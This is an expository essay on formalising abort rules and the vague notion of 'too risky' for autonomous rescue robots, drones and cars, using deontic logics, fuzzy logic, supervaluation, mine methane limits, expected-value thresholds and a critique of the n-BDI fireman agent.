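Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules proposed by Intel's Mobileye division that should prevent accidents if every car follows them. They analysed four of the six rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way unless given it, and do not wait forever for a perfect gap. They left out "Be careful of areas with limited visibility" and the duty to avoid an accident if one can do so without causing another, because both were too vague to formalise. A rule such as "Abort when it becomes too risky" would also be too vague.

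The second version of the rule against rear-end collisions requires the car to refrain from *deliberately* ensuring a collision, where "deliberately" means that it had an alternative. A car with no alternative trivially satisfies this rule. The first version said that the car ought to see to it that it hits nobody from behind, but a car can end up, through no fault of its own, where a collision is unavoidable, and no engineer can design a controller that meets an impossible duty. An abort rule could take the same form as the second version. A trapped fireman would then not be in breach of it, but a separate log would have to record how the fireman became trapped.

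The first version of the right-of-way rule had a stranger consequence. A car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop acquires a duty to make everyone else give way. The rule amounts to "either do not proceed, or have everyone's permission", and in this logic an agent that ought to secure one of two things, and can no longer secure the first, ought to secure the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced the rule with a duty of the whole group to give somebody the right of way, and a ban on any car proceeding without it. The new ban still has an either-or form, so the problem may remain. A drone blown into closed airspace under the rule "enter only with clearance" would likewise acquire a duty to get clearance, which only someone else can give.

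They also object to the RSS principle that a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. In everyday driving, a car that brakes repeatedly can make the driver behind it brake, causing a third driver to crash into the second. They formalise the RSS position as allowing the car to "refrain from refraining" from bringing about such a crash. In STIT logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so RSS would allow cars to help cause accidents between other vehicles.

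The conclusion is plausible, but the proof does not fully cover the example. The formula describes a car that *ensures* a crash, whereas heavy braking usually only makes one more likely. As in the roof example, the formula leaves out probability. The worry still applies to rescue work, where a robot whose rules cover only its own safety could follow them all while retreating through the one doorway that a crew needs.

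### Norms on named actions

"See to it that you are outside" describes a result and leaves the agent to find a way to achieve it. Action-based logics instead attach norms to named actions, such as landing or flying home. In dynamic deontic logic, which goes back to work by John-Jules Meyer in the 1980s, an action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state marked as a violation. This is written [α]V, where α is the action and V marks a violation. An action is obligatory if doing anything else leads to V.

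Suppose the fireman has to do two things in sequence, close a door and then leave. In Meyer's view, the fireman fails if it does something other than close the door, or closes the door and then does something other than leave. A program that checked only whether the fireman ended up outside would miss the first kind of failure, and an open door can let the fire spread.

The situation calculus, a formalism for reasoning about action and change, represents a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* adds rules of the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. It ranks courses of action by how well they fit the rules, and an obligation covers exactly the best available options. An obligation to abort therefore does not imply an obligation to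 abort or carry on searching, which avoids Ross's paradox.

The method handles Chisholm's example without contradiction. Applied to a fireman that first calls or does not call, and then aborts or stays, it gives these ranks:

| First step | Second step | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Does not call | Aborts | 0 |
| Calls | Aborts | 1 |
| Calls | Stays | 1 |
| Does not call | Stays | 2 |

The two middle rows are a problem because, once the fireman has called, it does equally well by leaving or staying, so the call removes its reason to leave. The dyadic ranking above avoids this by ranking leaving after a call above staying after a call. The tie comes from the ranking method, which Claßen and Delgrande chose for simplicity, and they plan to study others.

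### Letting an emergency rule override an ordinary one

Fire crews follow many rules that have exceptions. Suppose a firefighter entering a building should not go in alone, but one entering a building with a trapped child should go in at once, even without a partner. In standard deontic logic, these two rules contradict each other when a child is trapped inside and the firefighter goes in.

Claßen and Delgrande's method gives priority to the more specific rule. In their example, one should not eat with one's hands, except when eating pizza. The method correctly ranks eating pizza by hand as better than eating it with cutlery. But it ranks eating no pizza as better than both, so one ought not to eat pizza at all, as Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge. For the firefighter, staying out of the child's building would get rank 0, entering it alone rank 1, and waiting for a partner before entering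 it rank 2. A planner that minimised rank would therefore avoid the building where the child is trapped.

In default reasoning, an agent draws a conclusion unless it has information against it. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) combines this with a logic of permitted and forbidden actions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car that is permitted to drive on a road is by default also permitted to overtake. If the car learns that overtaking is not permitted, perhaps because of roadworks, it withdraws that conclusion. Similarly, an autonomous fireman could by default be permitted to enter any building at its assigned site until it receives an evacuation order.

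The order prevails here because it is a firm premise and the permission is only a default. If both were defaults, the agent could accept one and reject the other, and its conclusions would be acceptable whichever it chose. An emergency rule therefore has to be a firm premise or have explicit priority, as in the rules for the closed airspace. The logic of Castro and colleagues also has no operator for obligation, so a duty to abort would have to be written as a ban on every other action.

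Overriding rules can also hide violations. Pigozzi and van der Torre illustrate this with another version of the cottage rules, in which there should be no fence, any fence should be white, and a cottage near a cliff should have a fence. A fence near the cliff is an exception, but a fence anywhere else is a violation and the owner should take it down. A logic that drops the "no fence" rule in both cases cannot distinguish the exception from the violation. The same confusion would be dangerous with a fireman that is still inside after the abort signal. It should stay if its commander has told it to hold a door open for others, but get out if it has simply disobeyed.

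### Computing with the logics

| Logic | The fireman ought to abort if ... | Main difficulty for software |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | it aborts in every ideal world | Rules for what to do after a violation can make the whole set contradictory |
| Dyadic | it aborts in the best worlds that fit the given condition | The program must know which facts to treat as fixed |
| Dominance act utilitarianism | every undominated action guarantees that it aborts | Someone must assign values to histories, and probabilities play no part |
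| Situation calculus with ranked rules | aborting covers exactly the best-ranked options | The ranking can have side effects that nobody intended |
| Default reasoning over actions | every other action is forbidden | New information can overturn earlier conclusions |

Software can work with all of these to some extent. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, van Berkel (2023) credits Murakami with proving in 2005 that the logic of Horty's theory is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an algorithm for checking whether a particular machine has a particular obligation.

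The designer describes the machine as a network of states and actions, with a number attached to each transition. For each action available at the start, the algorithm computes the lowest and highest value that could result. It discards any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest. Then it uses an existing verification technique to check whether all the remaining actions guarantee the obligation. The computation grows in proportion to the size of the network but exponentially with the length of the formula, so short rules take much less computation to check. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that the algorithm is correct, but they do not test it on a vehicle.

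Comparing only the lowest and highest values can miss obvious duties. Suppose that continuing with a breathing mask is worth 10 if the roof holds and 1 if it falls, while continuing without one is worth 9 if the roof holds and 0 if it falls. Wearing the mask is better in both cases. But its lowest value, 1, is not above the highest value without the mask, 9, so the algorithm would keep both actions and find no duty to wear it.

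Claßen and Delgrande translate their rules into a cost that ordinary planning software can minimise. Every action adds its rank to a running total, and no later action can reduce it. The approach is practical because it needs no special reasoning program, but two violations of rank 1 add as much to the total as one of rank 2. A designer therefore cannot use these totals to express that staying in a collapsing building is worse than any number of missed radio calls.

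The proof that the translation is correct depends on conditions that are easy to guarantee only for rules that never test a changing fact about the world. "If you do not abort, call for backup" is such a rule because it mentions only actions, whereas "If the rescue is risky, abort" tests a risk that changes during the mission. The translation may still work for rules like the second, but the designer would have to show that separately, after giving the program a way to decide whether the rescue is risky.

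## Deciding what counts as too risky

Uncertainty and vagueness can each keep a rescuer from knowing whether a building is too risky. Uncertainty comes from missing facts, such as the temperature behind a closed door, and better sensors can reduce it. They don't help with vagueness, which arises because "too risky" has no sharp boundary. Even a rescuer that knew every temperature in the building, and knew that the chance of collapse was exactly 8%, might not know whether 8% is too much.

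The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* similarly distinguishes two kinds of borderline case. A boy may be a relative borderline case of "obese" because nobody can tell by looking at him, but his mother can settle the question by calculating his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could settle it.

The same degree of belief can reflect either uncertainty or vagueness. The fireman agent at gateHouse believes to degree 0.5 that the situation is risky. This could mean that it is half sure the building is plainly dangerous, in which case it should look for more evidence, or that the building is definitely halfway between safe and dangerous, in which case more evidence won't help.

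### A hazard that rises slowly

Vague words give rise to an old puzzle called the sorites, after the Greek word for a heap. The usual version takes grains away from a heap of sand one at a time. Here is a version for methane leaking into a tunnel:

1. Air with no methane is not too risky to work in.
2. If one level of methane is not too risky, a level 0.01 percentage points higher is not too risky either.
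3. Therefore, air with 5% methane is not too risky to work in.

The first line is true and the second is hard to deny, but applying the second 500 times leads to the third. According to the Phoenix Fire Department's *Natural Gas Emergencies* (2026), natural gas burns at concentrations from 4% to 15%, so a spark could ignite the air in line 3. A robot that compared each reading only with the previous one could make this mistake. If the gas rose by 0.01 percentage points a minute, the robot would stay for more than eight hours because no single increase would make it leave.

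In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, rejecting line 2 means that at some level another 0.01 points makes the air too risky. Philosophers called epistemicists accept that this boundary exists but hold that nobody can find it. A robot can't use such a boundary, so its designer has to draw one or find a way to do without one.

### A methane reading near the limit

US mining regulations use methane levels to define when an area is too risky for most workers. *Actions at 1.0 percent methane* (2025), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires everyone to leave the affected areas of certain underground metal and nonmetal mines if methane reaches 1.0%, and to stay out until it falls below 0.5%. The only exception is for competent people needed to change the ventilation.

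Suppose a robot searching such a mine for missing miners follows the same limits, and its detector shows 0.90%. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) also allows an approved detector to show anything from 0.80% to 1.20% in air with 1.00% methane, and anything from 0.35% to 0.65% in air with 0.50%. With an error of up to 0.20 percentage points, a reading of 0.90% could come from air with between 0.70% and 1.10% methane, so the robot can't determine whether the methane has reached the limit.

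Even those ranges are not guaranteed, because the approval test allows two readings out of ten at each level to fall outside them. The testers also take the readings at 50 to 70°F, so the results are a poor guide to readings in a tunnel with a fire in it.

### One sharp limit or two

The simplest way to define "too risky" is as 1.0% methane or more. Philosophers call this a precisification. Since a precisification can't be true or false, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests judging it by its simplicity, its fit with existing usage and its fruitfulness. The main objection is that the line is arbitrary, because air at 0.99% is hardly safer than air at 1.00%, but the robot must treat only the second as too risky.

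Fire departments do change such thresholds, even when the hazard stays the same. The Sacramento Regional Fire Departments' *Flammable Gas Response Operations* (2012) has crews ventilate a building when gas exceeds 10% of the lower explosive limit, the lowest concentration that can ignite. The 2024 version has them ventilate at any gas reading.

A limit on methane also leaves open what the robot should do when it doesn't know the level. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) combines conditional norms with a logic of belief, so that a norm's application can depend on what the agent believes. With such a logic, a designer could write the mine rule in three ways:

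- Leave if the methane is at 1.0% or more.
- Leave if you believe that the methane is at 1.0% or more.
- Leave unless you believe that the methane is below 1.0%.

At a reading of 0.90%, a robot that takes account of the sensor error has neither belief. Under the first rule, it may already be in violation without being able to tell. The second rule lets it stay, and the third makes it leave. The third is the safest for the robot, which would leave at any reading of 0.80% or more because air at the limit can produce a reading that low, but it would sometimes abandon a search in air with little more than 0.60% methane.

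A single limit would also send the robot back and forth, like the fireman near its abort level. Suppose the methane stays at 1.00% and the detector shows 0.97%, 1.04%, 0.95% and then 1.02%, all within its allowed error. A robot with one limit at 1.00% would carry on, turn back, go in again and turn back again. It would use up its battery and search very little of the tunnel.

The mine rule avoids this by setting a lower limit for going back in. Once the robot has left at 1.04%, it stays out until a reading falls below 0.50%. At any constant gas level in this range, the allowed detector error spreads the readings over at most 0.40 points, which is less than the 0.50 points between the two limits. Steady gas therefore can't produce both a reading that sends the robot out and one that lets it back in, unless the detector's error exceeds the allowed amount. The lower limit also gives a number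 to the condition clear(R), which the "stay out" norm for the fireman left undefined.

US coal-mine rules include both separate and shared methane limits for withdrawing people and resuming work. According to the eCFR's *Actions for excessive methane* (2026), people must normally withdraw when methane in the air returning from a working section reaches 1.5%, and work may resume below 1.0%. An alternative rule uses 1.5% for both, but only with high airflow, continuous monitoring with an alarm, and continuous spreading of rock dust. *Actions at 2.0 to 2.5 percent methane in bleeder systems*, from the US mine safety agency MSHA, adds a time limit. At 2.0%, mining stops on the affected ventilation splits. People must leave if the level reaches 2.5%, or if it has not fallen below 2.0% within 30 minutes.

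Separate sharp limits for leaving and re-entering are no less arbitrary than a single limit, and they make the right action depend on the robot's history as well as on the gas level. At 0.90%, a robot that has been inside all along may continue, while an identical robot that left ten minutes ago must wait outside, even if it is nearer to a miner.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The designer chooses a membership function, which converts a measurement into a degree. If m is the percentage of methane, one function for the mine is:

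risky(m) = 0 if m ≤ 0.5

risky(m) = (m − 0.5) / 0.5 if 0.5 < m < 1.0

risky(m) = 1 if m ≥ 1.0

At 0.90% methane, "too risky" is true to degree 0.8, or anywhere from 0.4 to 1 given the sensor error. The 0.8 is a degree of truth, not an 80% chance of an explosion or an 80% chance that the methane has passed the limit. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* describes how the mathematician Émile Borel used probabilities to represent vague words with a smooth curve instead of a sudden step, before fuzzy logic did something similar with degrees of truth.

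To combine statements, the robot needs rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if". One standard set carries the name of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. Here p and q are the degrees of two statements:

| Connective | Degree of the combined statement |
|---|---|
| not p | 1 − p |
| p and q | max(0, p + q − 1) |
| p or q | min(1, p + q) |
| if p then q | min(1, 1 − p + q) |

These rules explain why the sorites argument is tempting. Between 0.5% and 1.0%, each rise of 0.01 points lowers the degree of "not too risky" by 0.02. Each step of the argument, "if this level is not too risky, the next one is not either", is therefore true to degree 0.98, which is easy to mistake for fully true. But each step joined to the others with "and" lowers the degree of the whole by another 0.02, so all fifty steps together are true to degree 0.

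The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that this replaces one artificial line with infinitely many, such as the line between statements true to degree 0.80 and those that are truer, and that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a possible reply, which is that adding lines can improve a model. Straight lines model a circle badly, but a polygon gets closer to a circle with every side one adds. The philosopher Nicholas Smith goes further and argues that any correct theory of vagueness must include degrees of truth.

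Rules for connectives such as "and" can produce results that would mislead a rescuer. A common alternative to Łukasiewicz's rule gives "p and q" the lower of the two degrees of truth. If "the air is too risky" is true to degree 0.5, this alternative also gives 0.5 to "the air is too risky and not too risky", which is high for a contradiction. Łukasiewicz's rule gives the contradiction 0, but it also gives 0 to "the air is hot and smoky" when each half is true to degree 0.5, so a robot with that abort condition would treat two moderate dangers as no danger.

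The robot must either leave or stay, even when a situation counts as too risky only to some degree, such as 0.8. Somebody therefore has to choose the degree at which it leaves, which brings back a sharp line. Degrees are more useful when the response can also vary, for example if the robot makes shorter trips as the gas concentration rises.

### A band of borderline cases

Supervaluation keeps the two truth values but doesn't give one to every statement. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine argues in *Vagueness Truth Logic* that borderline sentences have no truth value.

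Suppose any limit from 0.5% to 1.0% is an acceptable way to make "too risky" precise. Air at 0.90% is then borderline, because it is too risky if the limit is 0.80% but not if it is 0.95%. The statements "air at 0.90% either is or is not too risky" and "if 0.90% is too risky, 0.95% is too" are still true, because they hold wherever in that range the limit is set. Because of the sensor error, a robot that reads 0.90% can't tell whether the air is borderline or plainly too risky, but it can rule out that the air is plainly safe.

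Supervaluation has the odd consequence that "There is a sharp boundary" is true, although no particular number is the boundary. This is because, wherever one puts the limit, there is some level at which another 0.01 points makes the difference. Supervaluationists tend to add that the claim shouldn't be taken at face value, and critics think this concedes their objection.

The more pressing difficulty for a robot is that the theory doesn't determine what to do inside the band. At 0.90%, the robot stays if the norm requires it to leave when "too risky" is true, but leaves if the norm permits it to stay only when "not too risky" is true. The designer has to choose a default, as with a drone at the edge of closed airspace. The band also has sharp edges, though nothing makes 0.50% an acceptable limit and 0.49% an unacceptable one. Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness, meaning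 that "borderline" itself has borderline cases.

### Ordered levels and asking a human

Many organisations sort risks into levels instead. In the mine, methane below 0.5% could count as low, from 0.5% up to 1.0% as moderate, and 1.0% or more as high. The robot would search freely at the low level, go no further in at the moderate level, and leave at the high one. This scale groups 0.51% with 0.99% but not 0.99% with 1.00%, so it has the problem of the sharp limit at both boundaries. The levels are also ranked without any measure of how far apart they are, so nobody can tell from the labels alone whether moderate gas and moderate heat together make a high risk.

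The robot could also refer borderline readings to a human commander, who may know things the rule-writer left out, such as how many miners are missing. But the commander has to interpret the same vague words with a poorer view of the tunnel, and the radio may not work underground. The robot therefore needs a default for when no answer comes, perhaps moving towards the exit while it waits. Somebody has to decide which readings are borderline enough to ask about.

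The treatments give the following results for three readings taken at face value:

| Treatment | 0.45% | 0.90% | 1.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sharp limit | Continue | Continue | Leave |
| Separate limits | Continue or go back in | Continue if inside, wait if already out | Leave |
| Fuzzy degree of "too risky" | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Supervaluation | Not too risky | No truth value | Too risky |
| Ordered levels | Low | Moderate | High |
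| Referral | Continue | Ask the commander | Leave |

### Obligations with more than two values

Deontic logic can use these ideas too. Suppose "if the air is too risky, the robot ought to leave" is fully true and "the air is too risky" is true to 0.8. Under Łukasiewicz's rule for "if", the duty to leave must then hold to at least 0.8. If "a miner is within reach" is true to 0.6, a matching rule creates a duty to stay of at least 0.6. A program could compare the two duties and have the robot leave, but the comparison is dubious because the numbers measure how well two descriptions fit the scene, not whether a miner matters more than a robot.

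*A survey of paraconsistent logics*, published in 2011, describes a paraconsistent deontic logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Like standard deontic logic, it uses possible worlds, but a statement in a world can be true, false, or both. A statement holds in a world if its value there is true or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every world where all its premises hold.

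Suppose that at 0.90% "the air is too risky" has the value both. Its negation then has the value both as well. Add two rules:

If the air is too risky, the robot ought to leave.

If the air is not too risky, the robot ought not to leave.

Both conditions hold, so both duties hold. In standard deontic logic, this conflict would make everything obligatory, including blowing up the tunnel. In the three-valued logic, "the robot leaves" can have the value "both" (true and false) in every ideal world, while "the robot blows up the tunnel" is false there. The contradiction therefore doesn't disrupt the robot's other rules. But a real robot can't both leave and stay, and the logic doesn't determine which it should do.

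*From Actions to Obligations* (2026) takes a third approach, in which an agent ought to take the action with the highest expected deontic value. This is the average deontic value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of a collapse therefore affects what the agent ought to do, which it doesn't in Horty's theory.

### Working out a threshold from the stakes

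Expected values can also supply the number that "too risky" lacks. Suppose that continuing gains B if nothing collapses and loses L if something does, and that aborting is worth 0. If p is the probability of collapse, the expected value of continuing is:

(1 − p)B − pL

Continuing is better than aborting when this is above 0. Rearranging gives:

p < B / (B + L)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two stakes. In this table, losing the fireman counts as 1 and so does saving a victim:

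| Situation | B | L | Continue if the chance of collapse is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim who will certainly live if nothing collapses | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A 25% chance of saving a victim | 0.25 | 1 | 20% |
| Nobody left to save | 0 | 1 | 0%, so always abort |
| A 25% chance of saving a victim, with a robot worth 0.01 of a life | 0.25 | 0.01 | 96% |

No single threshold suits all of these rescues. With a fixed threshold of 35%, the fireman would abandon the first victim at a 40% chance of collapse, although continuing has an expected value of +0.2. The fireman would also continue for the second victim at a 30% chance of collapse, although the expected value is about −0.13. The last row supports the earlier worry about copying a firefighter's abort rule into a machine, but it assumes that losing the robot harms nobody else. If a victim is following the robot to the door, or a crew would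 go in to recover it, L is much larger.

The formula also assumes that aborting is safe. At gateHouse, the fireman estimates only a 50% chance of surviving if it aborts. If q is the chance of dying on the way out, aborting has an expected value of −qL, and the threshold becomes (B + qL) / (B + L). With B at 0.25, L at 1 and q at 0.5, the threshold rises from 20% to 60%. A dangerous exit is therefore a reason to accept more risk inside, and a rule based only on conditions in the building would not account for it.

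The threshold is still vague when the stakes are imprecise. If L is 1 and B is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.4, the threshold lies between about 9% and 29%. The fireman should continue if the risk is below that range and leave if it is above, but risks within the range are borderline cases. This vagueness at least has an identifiable source, the uncertainty about B, and a better estimate of the victim's chances would reduce it.

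The formula also doesn't apply directly to a gas reading. Methane at 1.0% is a quarter of the lowest concentration that burns, and an explosion would need a richer pocket of gas and a spark, so the reading does not mean a 1% chance of an explosion. To use the formula, the robot would need a model that turns readings into probabilities. A regulator that doesn't trust such a model can limit the gas concentration itself, but that limit can't vary with what the robot might achieve.

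### The objection that this prices lives

Choosing B and L means stating how many victims' lives are worth one rescuer's. Many people think lives can't be compared this way, or that an engineer has no right to compare them. There is also a practical danger that once B is a value in a program, somebody can set it lower for an old victim than for a young one.

Defenders can reply that any threshold implies such a ratio. Rearranging the formula gives L/B = (1 − p)/p, so a commander who withdraws whenever the chance of collapse reaches 20% acts as if the loss were four times the possible gain. A 10% threshold implies a ratio of nine. Stating the ratio makes it easier to challenge.

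This reply is partly right, but the commander may not be weighing lives against each other at all. The limit might be a promise to the crew about what the department will ask of them, in which case it shouldn't rise whenever there are more victims inside. Simply counting lives would also allow a firefighter to face a 50% chance of death to save one victim, which is probably far more than any department would ask. A larger L can account for the people the firefighter would have saved later and the colleagues who would go in to find the firefighter. With L at 9 and B at 1, the threshold falls to 10%. But if designers adjust L until the threshold looks right, they are setting it by their own judgement of acceptable risk, and the formula only records that judgement.

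### How fire services word their rules

The most general fire-service rules contain no numbers. The Phoenix Fire Department's *Risk Management and Safety* (2018) tells crews to risk their lives "a lot, in a calculated manner," for savable lives, "a little" for savable property, and not at all for lives or property already lost. As in the B/(B + L) rule, the accepted risk falls to zero as the possible gain does. Crews must consider whether savable lives are likely to be present, whether any part of the building is survivable, and whether they can carry out the rescue and survive it. Under the department's *Fireground Strategy* (2018), the incident commander chooses between attacking from inside and defending from outside, and must keep re-evaluating that choice.

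Small differences in wording affect what such a rule requires. The Fire Department Safety Officers Association (FDSOA) supports a version in which crews "will" take risks for savable lives but "may" take them for property. Read literally, "will" creates an obligation and "may" gives permission. A program that copied the Phoenix wording would therefore have to send a robot in to save property, but under the FDSOA wording it could keep the robot outside.

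Fire Engineering's *A More Definite Risk Management Model* argues that crews can't apply "risk a lot to save a lot" without knowing roughly what "a lot" means. It proposes an ordered scale for the chance that someone inside can be saved, starting at "no reasonable chance". The scale follows the example of law, where "reasonable suspicion" and "beyond a reasonable doubt" mark levels of confidence without numbers. A human commander can use such a scale, but a robot would still need someone to specify which observations put a building at each level.

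Rules set numeric limits where a meter can measure the hazard. In Phoenix, the hot zone should include any area where gas reaches 10% of the lower explosive limit, or 0.4% gas. That is less than half the level at which the metal mine must withdraw its workers, but the limits have different purposes, since Phoenix crews may work inside the hot zone with breathing apparatus, full protective clothing and a protective hose line. Under the Phoenix procedure, crews should expand the zone "when in doubt". The procedure also states that its guidelines do not replace good judgement.

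Carroll County Department of Fire & EMS's *Inside Gas Leaks* (2025) requires fire engines to stop at least 330 feet from the address. More crews may go in only when the area is "deemed safe", but the document doesn't define a safe gas level. A robot could follow the first rule with a map, but it would have to ask someone whether the area was safe.

The mine rules leave the least to judgement. At the stated level, people must leave, and a supervisor can't use urgent work as a reason to keep them in. A mine operator can accept this more easily than a fire department can, because someone may die if a rescue is delayed, while a delay in ordinary mining costs money.

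### How drone rules use numbers

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for deciding whether a drone operation is safe enough to approve. *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024), published by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

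Operators work through ordered levels rather than calculating those probabilities for each flight. The drone's size and speed and the number of people below determine a ground risk class from 1 to 10. Protective measures can lower the class, but the method doesn't cover operations that still score above 7. The chance of meeting other aircraft determines an air risk class from a to d. Together, the two classes determine which of six assurance levels applies, and the operator must meet up to 17 safety objectives with low, medium or high robustness.

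For a ground risk class of 2 or less, a calculator from CAA Norway, the country's aviation authority, assigns assurance level I where encounters with other aircraft are extremely rare and level VI where they are common. The calculator also subtracts one or two points from the ground risk class for certain protective measures. Subtracting points makes sense only if each step on the scale represents a similar change in risk, which a ranking alone does not guarantee.

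SORA still leaves room for judgement. JARUS states that nobody should use it as a checklist, and the aviation authority has to decide whether the operator's evidence is good enough. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) added SORA 2.5 to the EU's guidance on its drone rules, and EASA kept version 2.0 in force alongside it.

Unlike an abort rule, SORA applies before the flight, so it does not determine when a drone over a flooded valley should turn back. Its target also differs in counting only harm to people and aircraft not involved in the operation. The target includes nothing corresponding to B, so the chance of finding somebody alive on a roof does not loosen it.

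A return-to-home limit does apply in flight. The simplest kind is a fixed battery level, but 30% may be plenty at 200 metres from base and too little at 5 kilometres against the wind. The turning point described earlier allows for distance and wind because it depends on the charge needed to get home. But on the way back, the remaining charge and the charge needed fall together, so the drone stays close to the limit throughout. A lull in the wind could release it to resume the search, and the next gust would turn it round again. A second limit on the charge could prevent this, but it is simpler to keep the duty to return in force until the drone lands.

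## A simulated rescuer that decides whether to abort

The fireman agent at gateHouse doesn't have to obey the abort norm. It estimates the consequences of leaving and staying, and leaves only if its estimate favors leaving by a set margin. Criado and colleagues published this design in 2014 as n-BDI (the "n" stands for "normative"). They tested it in simulation against a simpler fireman that leaves whenever the risk passes a fixed limit. A fixed limit is much easier to write and check, so n-BDI has to perform clearly better to justify the extra work.

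### Five stores and the rules that connect them

An n-BDI agent keeps its information in five stores, and each entry has a value between 0 and 1:

| Store | What the value measures | Entry at gateHouse |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | How certain the agent is | The rescue is risky, 0.5 |
| Desires | How much the agent wants something | Own survival, 1 |
| Intentions | How firmly the agent intends a goal, given its best plan | Continue the rescue, 1 |
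| Norms in force | *Salience*, the importance of the norm | The abort norm, 0.64 |
| Active instances | *Relevance*, how strongly the norm applies now | Abort gateHouse, 0.32 |

The first three stores come from an earlier model by Casali and colleagues, which had no norms. Criado and colleagues added the other two stores and new *bridge rules*. A bridge rule adds an entry to one store when other stores contain certain entries. One of the new rules creates the instance "abort gateHouse" from the abort norm and the fireman's beliefs.

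The fireman otherwise follows the usual belief-desire-intention cycle. When it updates its beliefs, it also updates its norms and instances. Before it forms intentions, it decides which instances it is willing to obey and creates a desire for each, which is the only way a norm can influence it. An obligation produces a desire to do what the norm requires, and a prohibition produces a desire to avoid what the norm forbids.

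### Working through the example

The fireman first combines its three experts' ratings of the abort norm (0.75, 0.2 and 0.8) into a salience. Each expert's reliability is 1 minus the average distance between that expert's rating and the other two:

First expert: 1 − (0.55 + 0.05)/2 = 0.7

Second expert: 1 − (0.55 + 0.6)/2 = 0.425

Third expert: 1 − (0.05 + 0.6)/2 = 0.675

The fireman multiplies each rating by the expert's reliability, adds up the three results and divides by the sum of the reliabilities:

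salience = (0.525 + 0.085 + 0.54) / 1.8 = 0.64

Next comes the relevance of the instance. The fireman multiplies the salience by its belief that the rescue is risky and its belief that it is on duty:

relevance = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

If the fireman comes to believe that the fire is out, it subtracts the strength of that belief from the relevance, down to a minimum of 0. A relevance of 0.32 therefore falls to 0 once the fireman is 32% sure that the fire is out.

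The third value, *willingness*, is the average desirability of the consequences of obeying, minus the average desirability of the consequences of disobeying. Each average weights the consequences by their probabilities. If the fireman obeys, it will certainly have aborted, which it neither wants nor dislikes in itself (0), and it has a 50% chance of surviving, which it fully wants (1). If it disobeys, it will certainly have carried on (0), and it has a 25% chance of saving a victim (1). So:

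willingness = 0.5/(1 + 0.5) − 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.13

Willingness can range from −1 to 1. The fireman creates a desire to abort if its willingness exceeds a compliance threshold, which is 0.05 in this example. The strength of the new desire is:

desire = relevance × willingness = 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04

The paper prints the last line as "0.32 × 0.01 = 0.04". This must be a misprint, because the willingness is 0.13 everywhere else and 0.32 × 0.01 is about 0.003.

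The fireman then gives up its intention to continue and leaves the building. Criado and colleagues justify this by noting that the agent has a plan for leaving. They do not explain how a desire of 0.04 overcomes an intention with a value of 1 and a desire to save the victims, also with a value of 1.

### The risk barely affects the decision

The test for aborting uses only willingness, which doesn't depend on the salience of the norm or the belief that the rescue is risky. If that belief rose from 0.01 to 1, the desire to abort would grow from less than 0.001 to about 0.09, but willingness would stay at 0.13. The fireman would leave in both cases, although the norm is supposed to apply when a rescue is too risky.

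The experts' opinions have just as little effect. An expert rates a norm at 0 to report that it no longer exists. If two of the three experts did this and the third kept a rating of 0.8, the norm's salience would fall to 0.11, but the fireman would leave as readily as before.

In the general architecture, the strength of a desire can affect which intentions the agent forms, so a designer could give relevance a larger role. The fireman would stay if it compared the desire of 0.04, rather than the willingness of 0.13, with the threshold of 0.05.

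### What willingness measures

The calculation counts the fireman's survival as the benefit of obeying and the victims' survival as the benefit of disobeying. It leaves out the fireman's chance of surviving if it stays. If that chance were 45%, staying would save an average of 0.70 lives (0.45 + 0.25), against 0.50 for leaving. If it were only 5%, staying would save 0.30. The fireman's willingness to leave is therefore 0.13 in both cases, even though staying saves more lives in the first and leaving saves more in the second.

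When the fireman values both lives at 1, the formula becomes:

willingness = s/(1 + s) − v/(1 + v)

Here s is the chance that the fireman survives if it leaves, and v is the chance that it saves a victim if it stays. Neither fraction can exceed one half, and the second equals one half when v is 1. A fireman that is sure of saving a victim therefore never chooses to abort, even if it is certain to survive by leaving. This does little harm in the simulation, because the fireman is sure of saving a victim only while carrying one, and it is then already heading for the door. The problem would matter more for a robot that could get out alone but not with a victim.

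The 1 in each denominator comes from the act of leaving or staying, which is certain to follow from the choice but has no value for the fireman. Adding another such consequence, like an automatic radio message sent when he leaves, would change the result. The first fraction would fall from 0.5/1.5 to 0.5/2.5, willingness would drop to 0, and the fireman would stay. Summing probability times desirability without dividing by the total probability would avoid this, because a consequence with no value would add nothing.

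With the threshold of 0.08 used in the simulation, the fireman behaves as follows:

| Chance of surviving if it leaves | It leaves if its chance of saving a victim is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 72% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 1% |

The simulated fireman never aborts if its chance of getting out alive is below about 9%, even with no victim in sight. It therefore aborts most readily when it is near the door. A dangerous way out justifies staying only if staying is less dangerous, and the fireman never compares the two risks.

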